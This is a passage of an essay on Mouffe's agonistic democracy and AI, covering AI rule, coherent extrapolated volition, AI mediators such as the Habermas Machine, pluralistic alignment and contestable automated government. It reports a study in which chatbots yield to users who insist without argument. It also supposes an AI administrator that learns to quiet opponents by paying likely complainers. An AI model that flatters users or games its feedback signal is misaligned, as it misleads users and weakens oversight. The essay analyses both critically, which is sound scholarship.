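The argument that instructions can only make things worse also assumes that one arrangement is best. If the townspeople and the villagers rank the two plans differently, and neither ranking is mistaken, an instruction to leave the valley alone makes the outcome worse by one ranking and better by the other. Alexander's condition that people must first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide when "we" are satisfied. Those who still had doubts would be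 the first to lose out under a ruler they could never vote out.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, a reply partly directed at Alexander, Zhou (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Mouffe. He denies that anybody has a "coherent extrapolated volition", a single will that an AI could work out by asking what the person would want with more knowledge and reflection. He sees every person, group and AI as a coalition of wills struggling for control. Because no diplomacy can let all of them win, he concludes that "a permanent peace means permanent losers who are right to reject their own disempowerment".

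Zhou needs another premise to show that the losers are right to reject it. A fair decision may go against someone permanently without wronging them, as when a court settles the boundary between two farms. Mouffe can supply the premise, since she holds that political decisions rest on power as well as reasons and that nobody is entitled to make one permanent. Zhou also distrusts people who seek power more than Mouffe does, because he thinks they all put their own interests first. She wants the losers to seek power and expects them to use it for their side.

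### People who would prefer an impartial ruler

Advocates of AI government can reply that many people do not want to be anyone's adversary. A tenant may have lost every vote of her life to landowners, in a country where officials take bribes and judges belong to the governing party. If she would gladly trade her useless vote for an AI ruler that cannot be bribed and applies the same rules to her and her landlord, it seems condescending to tell her that she needs more political conflict.

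This reply is right that equal treatment by an incorruptible official is a great good, and that people who have always had it easily underrate it. But she can get this from an AI system that only administers rules, which people make and can change. An AI ruler would also have power over the rules themselves, and there impartiality helps her less. It could apply with perfect impartiality a formula that counts only homeowners, and she would lose her home without compensation.

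Mouffe would also suspect that people who say they are tired of politics are only tired of parties that offer them nothing different. That will be true of some people, but Mouffe has no right to assume it of everyone. Someone who understands the alternatives and still prefers to be ruled by an AI holds a political position, and on Mouffe's own terms a democracy should let that person campaign for it.

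Her party could win and still be an adversary in Mouffe's sense if the AI's authority ended after a fixed term unless voters renewed it, and if, during that term, the state kept enough people trained to govern. A permanent handover would deprive the party's opponents of all later elections. The tenant may give up her own vote, but her preference does not entitle her to give up her neighbour's vote or the future votes of children.

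## The case that AI can help people reach legitimate agreement

Nobody would have to give up a vote if an AI system only helped the villagers and the townspeople find out what they could agree on. Supporters of this use of AI think much political disagreement comes from haste, ignorance and badly run discussions, and that AI can reduce such disagreement without ruling anyone.

They share Habermas's ideal of a free discussion among equals, which Mouffe thinks can never end in a consensus that excludes nobody. Many deliberative democrats no longer aim for such a consensus, and some of their proposals are now close to Mouffe's position.

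### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

The best-known of these smaller aims is *meta-consensus*, which John Dryzek and the political scientist Simon Niemeyer set out in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). It means agreement on what is in dispute and why, without agreement on the answer, and it can concern values, beliefs or options. The townspeople might accept that attachment to a home is a legitimate consideration, even though they give it less weight than the villagers do. The villagers might accept that the engineers' flood forecast is credible, while still doubting it. Both groups might accept that the choice is between the reservoir (X), the barriers (Y) and the smaller reservoir with lower barriers (Z).

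Agreement about the options can make a vote more decisive. Suppose three groups of equal size rank the plans X-Z-Y, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z. One majority prefers X to Z, another prefers Z to Y, and a third prefers Y to X, so whichever plan wins, most people would rather have a different one. This cannot happen if everyone places the plans on a single scale, from most of the valley flooded to none, and prefers plans closer to their own ideal. Nobody would then rank Z, the middle plan, last, and majority voting would have a stable winner even though the groups still disagree about which plan is best.

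Mouffe would ask who drew the scale. A resident who thinks the town should move off the flood plain has no place on it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, looked for agreement in what people would want under better conditions than they will ever have. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) asks what a superintelligence should do if its builders could give it any goal. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. The AI would *extrapolate* everyone's volition by working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish to be. It would also model how people would influence one another as they matured together.

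Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. People's volitions are *coherent* where many of them agree strongly, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%, so this isn't a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

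The AI should leave options open where people's volitions diverge unpredictably, and it should call a programmer or shut down if the whole extrapolation is too chaotic. According to a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, it should not intervene where volitions do not cohere. For example, it would save people from extinction but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

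Yudkowsky wanted to remove people's motive to fight over who programs the AI. He imagines terrorists who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and asks how they would advise an atheist building a superintelligence. They could not expect him to program their creed, so they would tell him to extrapolate what everybody would want, believing that everybody would eventually share their creed. The atheist would give them the same advice. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but trust the same experimental method. Arbital concedes that this kind of agreement on a procedure is easier to get before anybody knows the result, and Mouffe would expect the conflict to start once people know it.

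Here the answer to her question about who is left out is, oddly, the actual person. A villager may insist on keeping her home while the AI reports that a wiser version of her would accept compensation. Yudkowsky sees this danger when humans make such claims, and would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, partly because people are so bad at extrapolating what someone would want. But even if the AI predicts her correctly, the villager has lost the argument to a version of herself she cannot question.

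There is also a problem with leaving alone the matters on which people diverge. People can eat different pizza toppings, but if the AI does nothing about the river, the whole town stays unprotected from floods. Inaction favours whoever gains from the present situation, and so does a rule that makes it easier to block a plan than to carry one out. Arbital suggests a fairer method for two people who must share one kind of juice. If no kind suits both, the helper should use something like a coin toss to decide who gets a kind they like, and choose one that the other can tolerate. This should appeal to Mouffe because nobody could call the loser irrational, although the loser would also need another chance to win.

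Yudkowsky's best reply is that he proposes only an *initial dynamic*, a way of asking humanity what arrangement it wants. The answer might be a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. If people would choose a democracy of adversaries after reflection, the AI should give them one. But someone still has to decide how to combine people's volitions, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, he accepts Thomas Cederborg's warning about one method, in which people bargain from a starting point where each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Under this method, if 1% of people truly wanted to torment everyone else, they could demand the whole future in return for not doing so.

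Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) later proposed, in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, that powerful AI should follow the "will of humanity", which they define as the set of everyone's considered preferences about possible futures. They suggest ways of measuring it, but they too leave open how to turn it into a single decision.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built a mediator called the Habermas Machine to find agreement among people as they are. They tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five, whose members never spoke to one another, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how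 each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election to select the leading drafts, which members then ranked themselves. They criticised the winner in writing and ranked revised versions.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to write statements. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus. The other members preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and Tessler and colleagues attach more importance to the AI's speed and its potential to serve much larger groups.

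The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People who only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. Groups did converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation matters more than whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

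An analysis of the text found that the AI's statements gave minority opinions at least proportionate weight. Minorities made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statement and 36% in the revised one. But opinion still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with majorities growing in 29–32% of rounds and minorities in 20–26%. Outside judges saw no difference between the AI's statements and the human ones in whether they included the minority view.

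The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier asylum from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. Mouffe could say that Brexit was the question that had already divided people into opposing camps, though one topic is thin evidence. The participants also had nothing to lose, since their statements decided no policy, and the researchers had screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The researchers therefore did not test the system on the conflicts closest to antagonism.

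A statement that everyone endorses may leave out what they disagreed about. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) reply that common ground can include disagreement. The paper cites Mouffe on the value of recognising legitimate differences, and suggests that a group might declare that it agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Such a statement would answer much of her objection. But the system selects the statement it predicts people will endorse most, and they may prefer a vague one to an accurate account of their disagreement. The researchers also warn that large groups could end up with short, bland statements.

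They suggest keeping large deliberations open to inspection by dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. Suppose 100 of the residents are villagers from the valley. If the organisers spread them evenly, each table has only one villager, and no table's statement represents the valley. If the organisers seat them together, the villagers fill ten tables and the valley has ten statements of its own. Even if everyone's opinions stay the same and the mediator is impartial, the seating plan could determine whether the villagers appear as a group.

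Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several of them. Volpe argues that Habermas regarded consensus as a precondition of discourse and did not want deliberation structured around reaching it. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think that technological fixes of this kind depoliticise public life. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article on the Communications of the ACM website, calls for AI that strengthens the human relationships in deliberation. Those relationships matter for Mouffe's theory because two people can approve the same paragraph without accepting each other as adversaries. In surveys, though, participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, which is a first step towards that acceptance.

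### Letting AI systems deliberate for people

Even with a fast mediator, people must read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI representatives do this for them. Its success depends on language models being able to deliberate, which Flechtner (2026) doubts in *The Deliberative Deficit*.

Flechtner measures meta-consensus with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate statements about an issue and rank the policy options. For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates how closely their ratings match and how closely their rankings match, and takes the gap between the two correlations. The index is

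1 − 2 × the average gap

If two people's ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.8 but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2, the gap is 0.6 and the pair scores −0.2. They largely agree on the considerations but draw different conclusions from them. If both correlations are −0.6, the pair scores a perfect 1, because they disagree about policy as much as they disagree about the considerations.

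The study covers 1,980 runs with five AI agents each, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. A third of the runs were controls without discussion. The agents' debates scored 2.94 out of 4 for quality, against 2.98 for a human comparison group. When the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, discussion raised their index by only 0.029, compared with 0.099 in the human assemblies. The agents' index rose most on a bridge in Fremantle and fell on Swiss healthcare and on begging in Uppsala, although 12 topics are too few to be sure of the pattern. The agents also began with about a third of the diversity of opinion in the assemblies. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave them personas based on real participants, which made their opinions more diverse than the humans', but their index still did not improve.

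These results concern off-the-shelf models from late 2025, and developers might train later ones to do better. For now they count heavily against AI representatives, because a conflict missing from the agents' initial opinions cannot appear in their agreement. They are less relevant to the Habermas Machine, which mediates between people. Flechtner objects that its high ratings cannot show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the AI found a wording they could all tolerate.

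The index cannot distinguish adversaries from enemies because, as Flechtner acknowledges, it does not measure power or recognition. If two camps rated every consideration in opposite ways and ranked the policies in opposite orders, every pair would score 1, even if each camp wanted to ban the other.

### Public input into an AI's rules

People can also deliberate about the formula a system applies. Tessler and colleagues recount how American patients, doctors and advocates revised the algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. The old one relied on waiting time and the years of life a recipient could expect to gain, and critics asked whether it was unfair to older people. After many rounds of public feedback, the designers produced a version that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it. The participants were arguing about much the same kind of question as the value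 of w in the flood plan, and most of them could accept the result. The process took 20 years, and AI mediators might make similar ones considerably shorter.

Saffron Huang and colleagues tried something similar with a chatbot in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They had roughly 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI "constitution", a written set of rules for training a model. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that won support in both of the opinion groups that emerged. The participants split over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so neither position entered the constitution. This filter produces rules that hardly anyone rejects, but it also leaves out the question on which participants were adversaries, and the model will still have to respond in some way when a user raises it.

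### Showing disagreement instead of averaging it

Researchers working on *pluralistic alignment* want AI systems to reflect the variety of human values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. If asked about the flood plan, an *Overton* model would present the whole range of reasonable answers, a *steerable* model could answer from the villagers' point of view on request, and a *distributional* model would give each answer about as often as the population does.

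Ordinary training works against this. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that developers usually compress people's judgements into a single reward score and often discard examples on which human raters disagree. The model then learns to imitate a consensus that does not exist. Bao and colleagues gave four models 91 invented prompts involving conflicting values, legitimate disagreement or missing information. The models recognised the difficulty and handled it appropriately in only 13.7% of responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The researchers chose hard cases to demonstrate a gap in existing tests, so these figures do not show how often models fail in everyday use.

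A model could also represent every view across millions of conversations and still tell each user what she wants to hear. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that alignment must bring disagreement into the individual conversation. They want a model to mark the limits of a view, point out when other reasonable views conflict with it, and change its position only for a reason. In their test, a user made a contested claim about values and then insisted on it without any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73.2% of 198 conversations. Independent coders judged 18.4% of its revisions principled and 49.1% capitulations. GPT-4o did worse on a smaller set of 100 conversations.

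The coders recorded a capitulation whenever the basis for a revision was unclear, so the reported share of capitulations may be too high. Vishwarupe and colleagues also report an average overall score of 0.21 for Sonnet, which does not fit their own formula. A reply can score above zero only if it states the limits of the view it expresses, and 11.6% of Sonnet's second replies did, so the average could not exceed 0.116. The finding that the models usually gave way does not depend on that score. Both models are now outdated, but they gave way because human raters reward agreement, and that may well persist.

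Mouffe has less to object to here than anywhere else in this literature, though she would ask who decides which views are reasonable enough to mention. Vishwarupe and colleagues raise the same problem about their own test. A strict coder might accept only peer-reviewed evidence as a reason for changing position, while a permissive one would also accept lived experience. They suggest reporting how the results vary with the coder's standards, which would make the exclusion visible but not remove it.

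### How much of the dispute is left

Erman and Knops argued that Mouffe's adversaries also need a shared understanding, and the concept of meta-consensus strengthens their argument. People who met her conditions for being adversaries would already have reached a good deal of meta-consensus. She cannot reject meta-consensus just because it requires a framework that some people will refuse, since her own account requires one too.

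Mouffe can still insist that every framework is a provisional result of power and must remain open to challenge. A deliberative democrat can agree, which leaves little philosophical disagreement between them. They may still differ about whether people come to share the framework mainly by exchanging reasons or by identifying with democratic practices. This difference matters for designing an AI mediator, because if Mouffe is right, a system that only improves the exchange of reasons will not be enough.

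People can also reach meta-consensus without making a decision. Even if an AI system helped the townspeople and the villagers understand exactly why they disagree about plans X, Y and Z, somebody would still have to choose one, and their shared understanding would not authorise the system to make that choice.

The resident who wants to move the town off the flood plain is in a weaker position than either side. Everyone else may sincerely endorse a statement that the town must choose among three plans. A mediator could correctly predict that she would rank Z first among them and record her as part of the agreement. To be an adversary, she must be able to add a fourth plan and campaign for it, even after the others have agreed on what the dispute is about.

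## Designing automated government so that it can be contested

Many designers and lawyers who work on AI accept much of what Mouffe says about conflict, and conclude from it that people can build automated systems that leave a legitimate place for those who oppose them. For example, the resident who wants to move the town off the flood plain could add her plan if the mediator's builders had given her a way to do it.

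### Adversarial objects

In *Adversarial Design* (2012), Carl DiSalvo used Mouffe's theory to describe a kind of design that provokes disputes. He is more interested in objects that challenge people's beliefs and values, and what they take to be fact, than in better ballots or polling places, which help existing politics run more smoothly. His examples include computer visualisations of networks of power, and everyday objects with microchips that help their users avoid surveillance.

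Mouffe's adversaries are people, whereas DiSalvo uses "adversarial" to describe designed things and how they work. For instance, engineers could publish a model of the flood plans that lets each resident enter her own price for a home and see which plan wins. The model would be adversarial in DiSalvo's sense because it would show that the official recommendation depends on the price chosen, but it would not make the residents adversaries in Mouffe's sense, since they could use it and still deny each other's right to take part. DiSalvo does not promise that design will change this. In an interview, Domus' *How can design contribute to democracy?* (2018), he says that design can help people examine a problem without necessarily solving it.

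### Crawford's question about algorithms

Kate Crawford (2016), in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, asked whether Mouffe's idea could apply to software that ranks and recommends items online. Most of it looks like the opposite of agonistic, because it selects winners from competing items without showing how. When a shopper on Amazon looked up the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, the site recommended books by people he had publicly attacked. The page showed that other customers had also bought these books, but didn't mention the dispute.

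Crawford's answer is to look beyond the calculation to the people around it. After the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit voted up a false theory that a missing student, Sunil Tripathi, was one of the bombers. The theory's top ranking made it look as if Reddit agreed, but users in the discussion underneath were calling it a witch hunt. Crawford suggests that sites such as YouTube and Facebook could attach a public discussion page to content they remove, as Wikipedia does with its articles, so that people can still read the objections.

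A news recommender could follow the same principle. One designed only for diversity might offer five articles on the flood from five outlets, all of which assume that the town needs a reservoir. An agonistic one would show the engineers' case for the reservoir next to the villagers' case against it, with a note that the two conflict.

Crawford departs from Mouffe by counting trolls and hackers as players in an agonistic system. In 2009, users of the forum 4chan rigged *Time* magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people so that the forum's founder won and the first letters of the top 21 names spelled out a message. This was a contest, but the two sides shared no rules and neither recognised the other as a legitimate opponent. People who can only trick a system also lose their influence as soon as its operators close the loophole. If the contest lies in the setting around an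 algorithm, that setting has to include recognised ways for people to win.

### Hildebrandt's rival models

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt wants the law to require rivalry in machine learning. *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018) proposed *agonistic machine learning* as a way to bring regulation by data-driven systems under the rule of law, and she developed the idea in 2019.

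Engineers who train a model have to choose a task, a measure of success and training data. Hildebrandt describes a model that learned from hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It was accurate on the records, but it rated patients with asthma or recent heart problems as low risk. Doctors immediately saw that this was backwards. Hospitals had routinely admitted these patients, and that care probably explains why they had done better than others.

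Hildebrandt concludes that engineers can always compute the same person in several ways, and that no single way defines her completely. She would therefore require companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning to explore and enable alternative ways of turning a person, event or action into data and modelling it. They would also have to disclose their choices and report results on more than one measure. If three reasonable models give a benefit claimant three different scores, officials can't present any one score as the truth about her.

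This partly answers the objection to AI government, which applies to an administrator whose objective is treated as the only rational one. But Hildebrandt's agonism is closer to scientific testing than to Mouffe's agonism. Hildebrandt expects rival models to expose mistakes and produce more robust results, and once the doctors had pointed out the mistake about asthma, nobody had a reason to defend it. Mouffe is concerned with disputes that remain after everyone has corrected their mistakes. Rival models help with these disputes only if some of them are designed around different values. Five models trained on the same inspectors' reports to detect the same offence may agree and still leave out the claimants' view.

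### An image generator based on agonism

Rival interpretations also achieve little if people ignore them. *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator based on Mouffe's theory to test how people respond to such interpretations. Google's Gemini had caused a scandal in early 2024 by drawing Nazi soldiers as people of colour, after its developers tried to make generated images more diverse. The researchers thought that developers who silently change what users ask for come across as patronising, and that challenging users openly would be better.

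They built four versions:

- A baseline drew whatever the user typed.
- A "diverse" version rewrote the request to specify each person's descent and gender, imitating the reported method behind the Gemini images.
- A third version suggested more detailed and attractive requests.
- An agonistic version looked for Wikipedia pages about the subject and ranked them by how contested they were, dividing the number of edits by the number of editors. A language model then used the most contested pages to write interpretations that contradicted what an average person might imagine. Each came with a source and a reason, and the user had to choose one before the system drew the final images.

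In sessions of about an hour, 29 students at one American university each made a collage of ten images of a subject such as World War II or "a Korean person". They began with the baseline version and then tried to improve the collage with the other three, in varying order.

With the agonistic version, 67% of the images participants added were ones they already had in mind, compared with 90% for the version with suggestions, 95% for the diverse version and 98% for the baseline. For 19% of the images, they accepted an interpretation that differed from their own as equally valid (the paper's introduction gives 21%). For another 4%, they found an error in their original idea or changed it significantly, which happened with no other version. One student asked for the signing of the Declaration of Independence, saw images based on Haiti's declaration, and realised they had thought only of the American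 one. Participants disliked the diverse version's silent corrections. One said its images of the Chinese Communist Revolution looked as if modern people had been "slapped into the wrong time period". When participants ranked the versions by how much control they felt, 86% put the agonistic one above the diverse one.

It is not surprising that people changed their minds more often with the agonistic version, because the two lead researchers had instructed it to contradict people's assumptions, and they interviewed the participants and classified the answers themselves. Still, the contrast with the diverse version suggests that people will consider a challenge if they can see the reasons for it and are free to refuse it.

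One student left an image of a Sudanese Arab out of the collage because it did not "resonate". A government often can't give people that freedom, and the villagers and the townspeople can't each have their own river. The students also lost nothing and never faced an opponent, since a language model wrote the opposing views. The experiment is therefore some evidence about whether people will reflect on other views, but not about whether losers will accept a binding decision or whether winners will let them try to reverse it.

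### Contestable AI in Dutch cities

Kars Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology work on decisions that bind people. They call an AI system *contestable* if it is open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, and the people it affects have an established way to argue with those who control it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) describes their framework as five features of a system and six practices for developing one.

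Alfrink and colleagues' framework for contestable AI includes explanations, human review and tools that let outsiders examine the system. One safeguard is to run every decision through a second automated system outside the organisation and send disagreements to a person. The framework also includes an agonistic approach to development, in which people who will be subject to the system argue with its developers about how to model them before it starts work. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a single round of consultation can become "participation theater". They drew the framework from a small number of academic papers, many of which proposed untested measures, and acknowledged in 2023 that they had not validated it.

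Dutch cities have given researchers reasons to design AI that residents can contest. During the pandemic, according to TU Delft's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, Rotterdam's police used camera cars to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart. In December 2022, long after the lockdowns had ended, the police received a reprimand for violating privacy law. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) designed a contestable camera car for Amsterdam, presented it in a video, and then interviewed civil servants who worked with AI for the city about what would make such a system hard to introduce. Because the car was imaginary, the interviews could reveal obstacles but not how residents would use their new powers.

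*Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024) then tested the idea with designers. It draws on Mouffe for the metaphor of an "Agonistic Arena", in which a public AI system is a place where people fight productively. In five workshops, 18 practitioners used a diagram based on the metaphor to redesign an existing public system, and came up with ten concepts. The paper also identifies two competing metaphors in discussions of public AI, the Black Box and the Sovereign. The workshops tested only whether the framework helps designers have ideas, so they don't show whether it helps a citizen overturn a decision.

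Alfrink and colleagues distinguish disputes about a single decision from disputes about the design of the whole system. The second kind can usefully be divided into disputes about how a model works and disputes about what it is for, because officials may be willing to change a model but refuse to discuss its purpose.

### A benefits refusal at three levels

Suppose an AI administrator decides who receives a housing allowance. For each claim, it estimates the probability p that the claimant is entitled to the money. Its objective treats a wrongful refusal as r times as bad as a wrongful payment. Refusing then has an expected cost of r × p, and paying has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the administrator pays when

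r × p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + r)

If r is 1, the system pays the allowance when p is above 50%. A cleaner who works irregular hours applies, and the system estimates p at 20% and refuses her.

She first challenges the *decision*. She finds that the system has counted one month's wages twice, and an official corrects the record. The correction would be enough for many claimants, but it raises her p only to 30%, so the refusal stands.

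She then challenges the *model*. It treats irregular earnings as a sign of undeclared income, because inspectors used to check people with irregular earnings more often. With help from a tenants' union, she gets the agency to adopt a rival model that compares cleaners with other cleaners. This may benefit everyone who works irregular hours. Her own p rises to 40%, but she still doesn't get the allowance.

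Finally, she challenges the *objective*. If r were 2, the administrator would pay whenever p was above 33%, and she would receive the money. But neither her payslips nor the rival model can show that r ought to be 2. A taxpayer who wants to keep it at 1 may say that every wrongful payment takes money from somebody who needs it more. The cleaner might also reject the whole calculation and say that everyone below a certain income should receive the allowance, with no prediction of whether they are honest.

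An agency could therefore handle appeals fairly and replace its models whenever someone found a fault, while giving people no way to challenge its objective. Mouffe's objection would still apply, because the cleaner would have standing to correct a wrong record but not to argue for a different policy.

### What current law covers

The law helps the cleaner most with the decision itself. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) note that three European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, can be read as providing for explanations so that people can contest algorithmic decisions. They add that lawyers disagree about whether a right to an explanation exists, and that the laws include no guidelines for turning their provisions into requirements for actual systems.

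The GDPR also gives people a right to human intervention, but only when a decision is fully automated. An agency might try to avoid this by having an official click to approve each refusal. Alfrink and colleagues' framework therefore asks for reviewers who have the authority to change a decision and more information than the system gave them. Governments could also adapt older remedies to decisions made with AI. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) mentions internal reviews, complaints procedures and appeals to a tribunal or court.

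Individual appeals are a poor way to challenge a model. Hildebrandt's *Code-driven Law* cites a 2019 report that a faulty algorithm had stopped welfare payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people in Sweden. If each of them had to appeal separately, officials could correct thousands of records without examining the fault in the algorithm.

Courts can sometimes stop an automated system altogether. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil-rights groups and a trade union had brought the case. The judges found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system assessed people. They accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, so the challengers stopped the system without changing its objective.

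European law requires organisations to state a specific and legitimate purpose for processing personal data, so the cleaner can find out what the agency says it is doing. But "deciding claims for housing allowance" describes the purpose equally well whether r is 1 or 2. To change r, she has to persuade the legislature or the ministry. This is mostly right, because a court that raised r for everybody after one claimant sued would take the decision away from all the other voters. But it means that legal rights to contest automated decisions are not enough without elections. If a handover took the objective away from elected politicians, a claimant could keep all these rights and still have no way to contest r.

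### Whether the system absorbs its opponents

Even a system with many channels for complaint may weaken opposition. Developers can connect complaints to the reward that a system learns from, and they should when the complaint is that the system has counted someone's wages twice. But a system that learns to reduce complaints might start paying people who are likely to complain and refusing people who are likely to keep quiet. It might also learn the wrong lesson from an honest complaint. When the cleaner says that the allowance should not depend on predictions at all, the system may use her case to improve its predictions. Like Disraeli, it could then satisfy claimants one at a time until the tenants' union had too few members left to demand anything else.

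The designers respond by keeping complaints visible as complaints. In the framework, Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing appeals so that people can compare their treatment with that of others and find fellow sufferers. In later work, they stress monitoring disputes for signs of a flaw in the whole system. If the cleaner's words are public, somebody can notice that 400 other people have also objected to the predictions. The agency can still learn from her case, but other people can now interpret it too.

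Many challengers also lack the time and money to fight. Someone who has just lost her housing allowance is poorly placed to study a statistical model. AI assistants can now draft her appeal in minutes, but the agency can use them to reply just as quickly, and it still has the records and the model. Alfrink and colleagues therefore want third parties to be able to act for claimants and groups to be able to challenge a system together. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, make a broader case for collective challenges as a protection against mistaken, exclusionary or arbitrary decisions. The SyRI case supports them, since organisations brought it and no claimant had to fight alone.

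A system whose operators also design the opposition to it is harder to deal with. An AI administrator could have a second AI argue against each of its decisions, and this might catch more mistakes than any tribunal. But the operators would choose what the second AI could object to. Sivakumar's *Agonistic Arrangements* describes a similar case without an AI opponent. The California Air Resources Board, an environmental regulator, based its discussions with its environmental justice committee on a computer model that already assumed a market-based approach. The committee's members knew well that this approach differed from their own, but however freely they could speak, they were discussing results that depended on it.

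The designers can reply that somebody sets the terms of every contest. Past majorities, for instance, wrote the rules of parliamentary procedure. Mouffe can still ask whether people who dislike the terms can change them. Alfrink and colleagues accept that people should be able to, since they want public AI systems to be revisable and reversible. Another possible answer is that opponents can build things of their own without asking the operators, as with DiSalvo's anti-surveillance devices.

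Contestable design is a good reply to Mouffe, but it doesn't help anyone who wants an AI to rule. If citizens can replace the system's objective, it has only delegated powers, however much of the government's work it does. A society might automate much of its administration this way and keep its political conflicts legitimate, but it would have to give up the idea of an AI that nobody can overrule.

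### How to tell a contest from a consultation

Agencies often describe a consultation as if it were a contest, because both involve meetings, comments and published replies. But the operators can lose a contest, whereas after a consultation they can do what they had already planned, however carefully they listened. A process is a contest if challengers who win the argument can then get a tribunal to order the agency to replace its model by a certain date, or if voters can elect a government that changes r. If the agency only has to take the challengers' views into account, the process is a consultation.

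The question needs a separate answer for each level. SyRI's opponents could defeat the system in court, but they could not have won an argument there about whether the state should spend less effort on catching welfare fraud. The cleaner could have a real contest over her payslip but only a consultation over the objective. Who chooses the subject also matters. If the agency asks the public whether r should be 1 or 1.2, even a binding vote leaves out people who want it to be 2 and people who want to abolish the predictions.

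Past cases are useful evidence of whether a system can be contested. An agency that has never lost a challenge may have been right every time, but this is hard to believe if it also appoints the judges and decides which questions they may hear. A new system has no past cases, so the government could hold a drill. For example, a town council could vote to change r, or to suspend the system for a month, and outside observers could check whether the change took effect and whether staff could still decide claims themselves. Many of the conditions for treating opponents as adversaries concern what people are allowed to do, and a drill would show whether they are able to do it. Voters may have a legal right to dismiss the system but be unable to use it in practice if nobody in the office remembers how to assess a claim.

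## Whether abundance would end political conflict

The cleaner who lost her housing allowance would hardly care how the agency weighs wrongful refusals if good homes cost almost nothing. Some people who expect AI and robots to make nearly everything cheap think politics in general would fade in the same way. They assume people become enemies mainly because goods are scarce, so a productive enough administrator would have few opponents to exclude. Mouffe thinks people could still divide into hostile camps however much they had.

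### The administration of things

The idea that plenty could replace politics is about two centuries old. In *Socialism*, Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, credits it to the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon, who declared in 1816 that politics was the science of production and that economics would absorb it completely. Engels adopted Saint-Simon's hope that people would one day stop ruling one another and only have to administer things.

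Engels argued in *Anti-Dühring* (1877) that abundance would end the need for a state. When a society produces little more than it needs to survive, nearly everyone has to work all day. A small class escapes this labour to look after the common business of government, law and science, then uses its position to exploit everyone else. It needs a state to keep them down. Once production is large enough for everyone to live well, a ruling class has no function. Society then takes over the means of production, and the state dies out because it has nobody left to repress.

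Engels therefore needed common ownership as well as plenty, a condition that is easy to forget when machines produce the plenty. Becker (2026), in *The End of Politics*, suggests that AI and robotics could make the pursuit of power meaningless. But Saint-Simon wanted bankers to direct all production by controlling credit, and Engels notes that they and the manufacturers would have kept a commanding and privileged position over the workers. Why the bankers should decide is a political question, and workers could ask the same about an AI administrator.

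The philosopher G. A. Cohen recalls in *Equality*, one of his Gifford lectures, that socialists once expected so much abundance that anyone could take what they needed from a common store without depriving anyone else. According to Kandiyali, Cohen thought Marx's communism depended on this limitless abundance, which he found implausible for ecological reasons.

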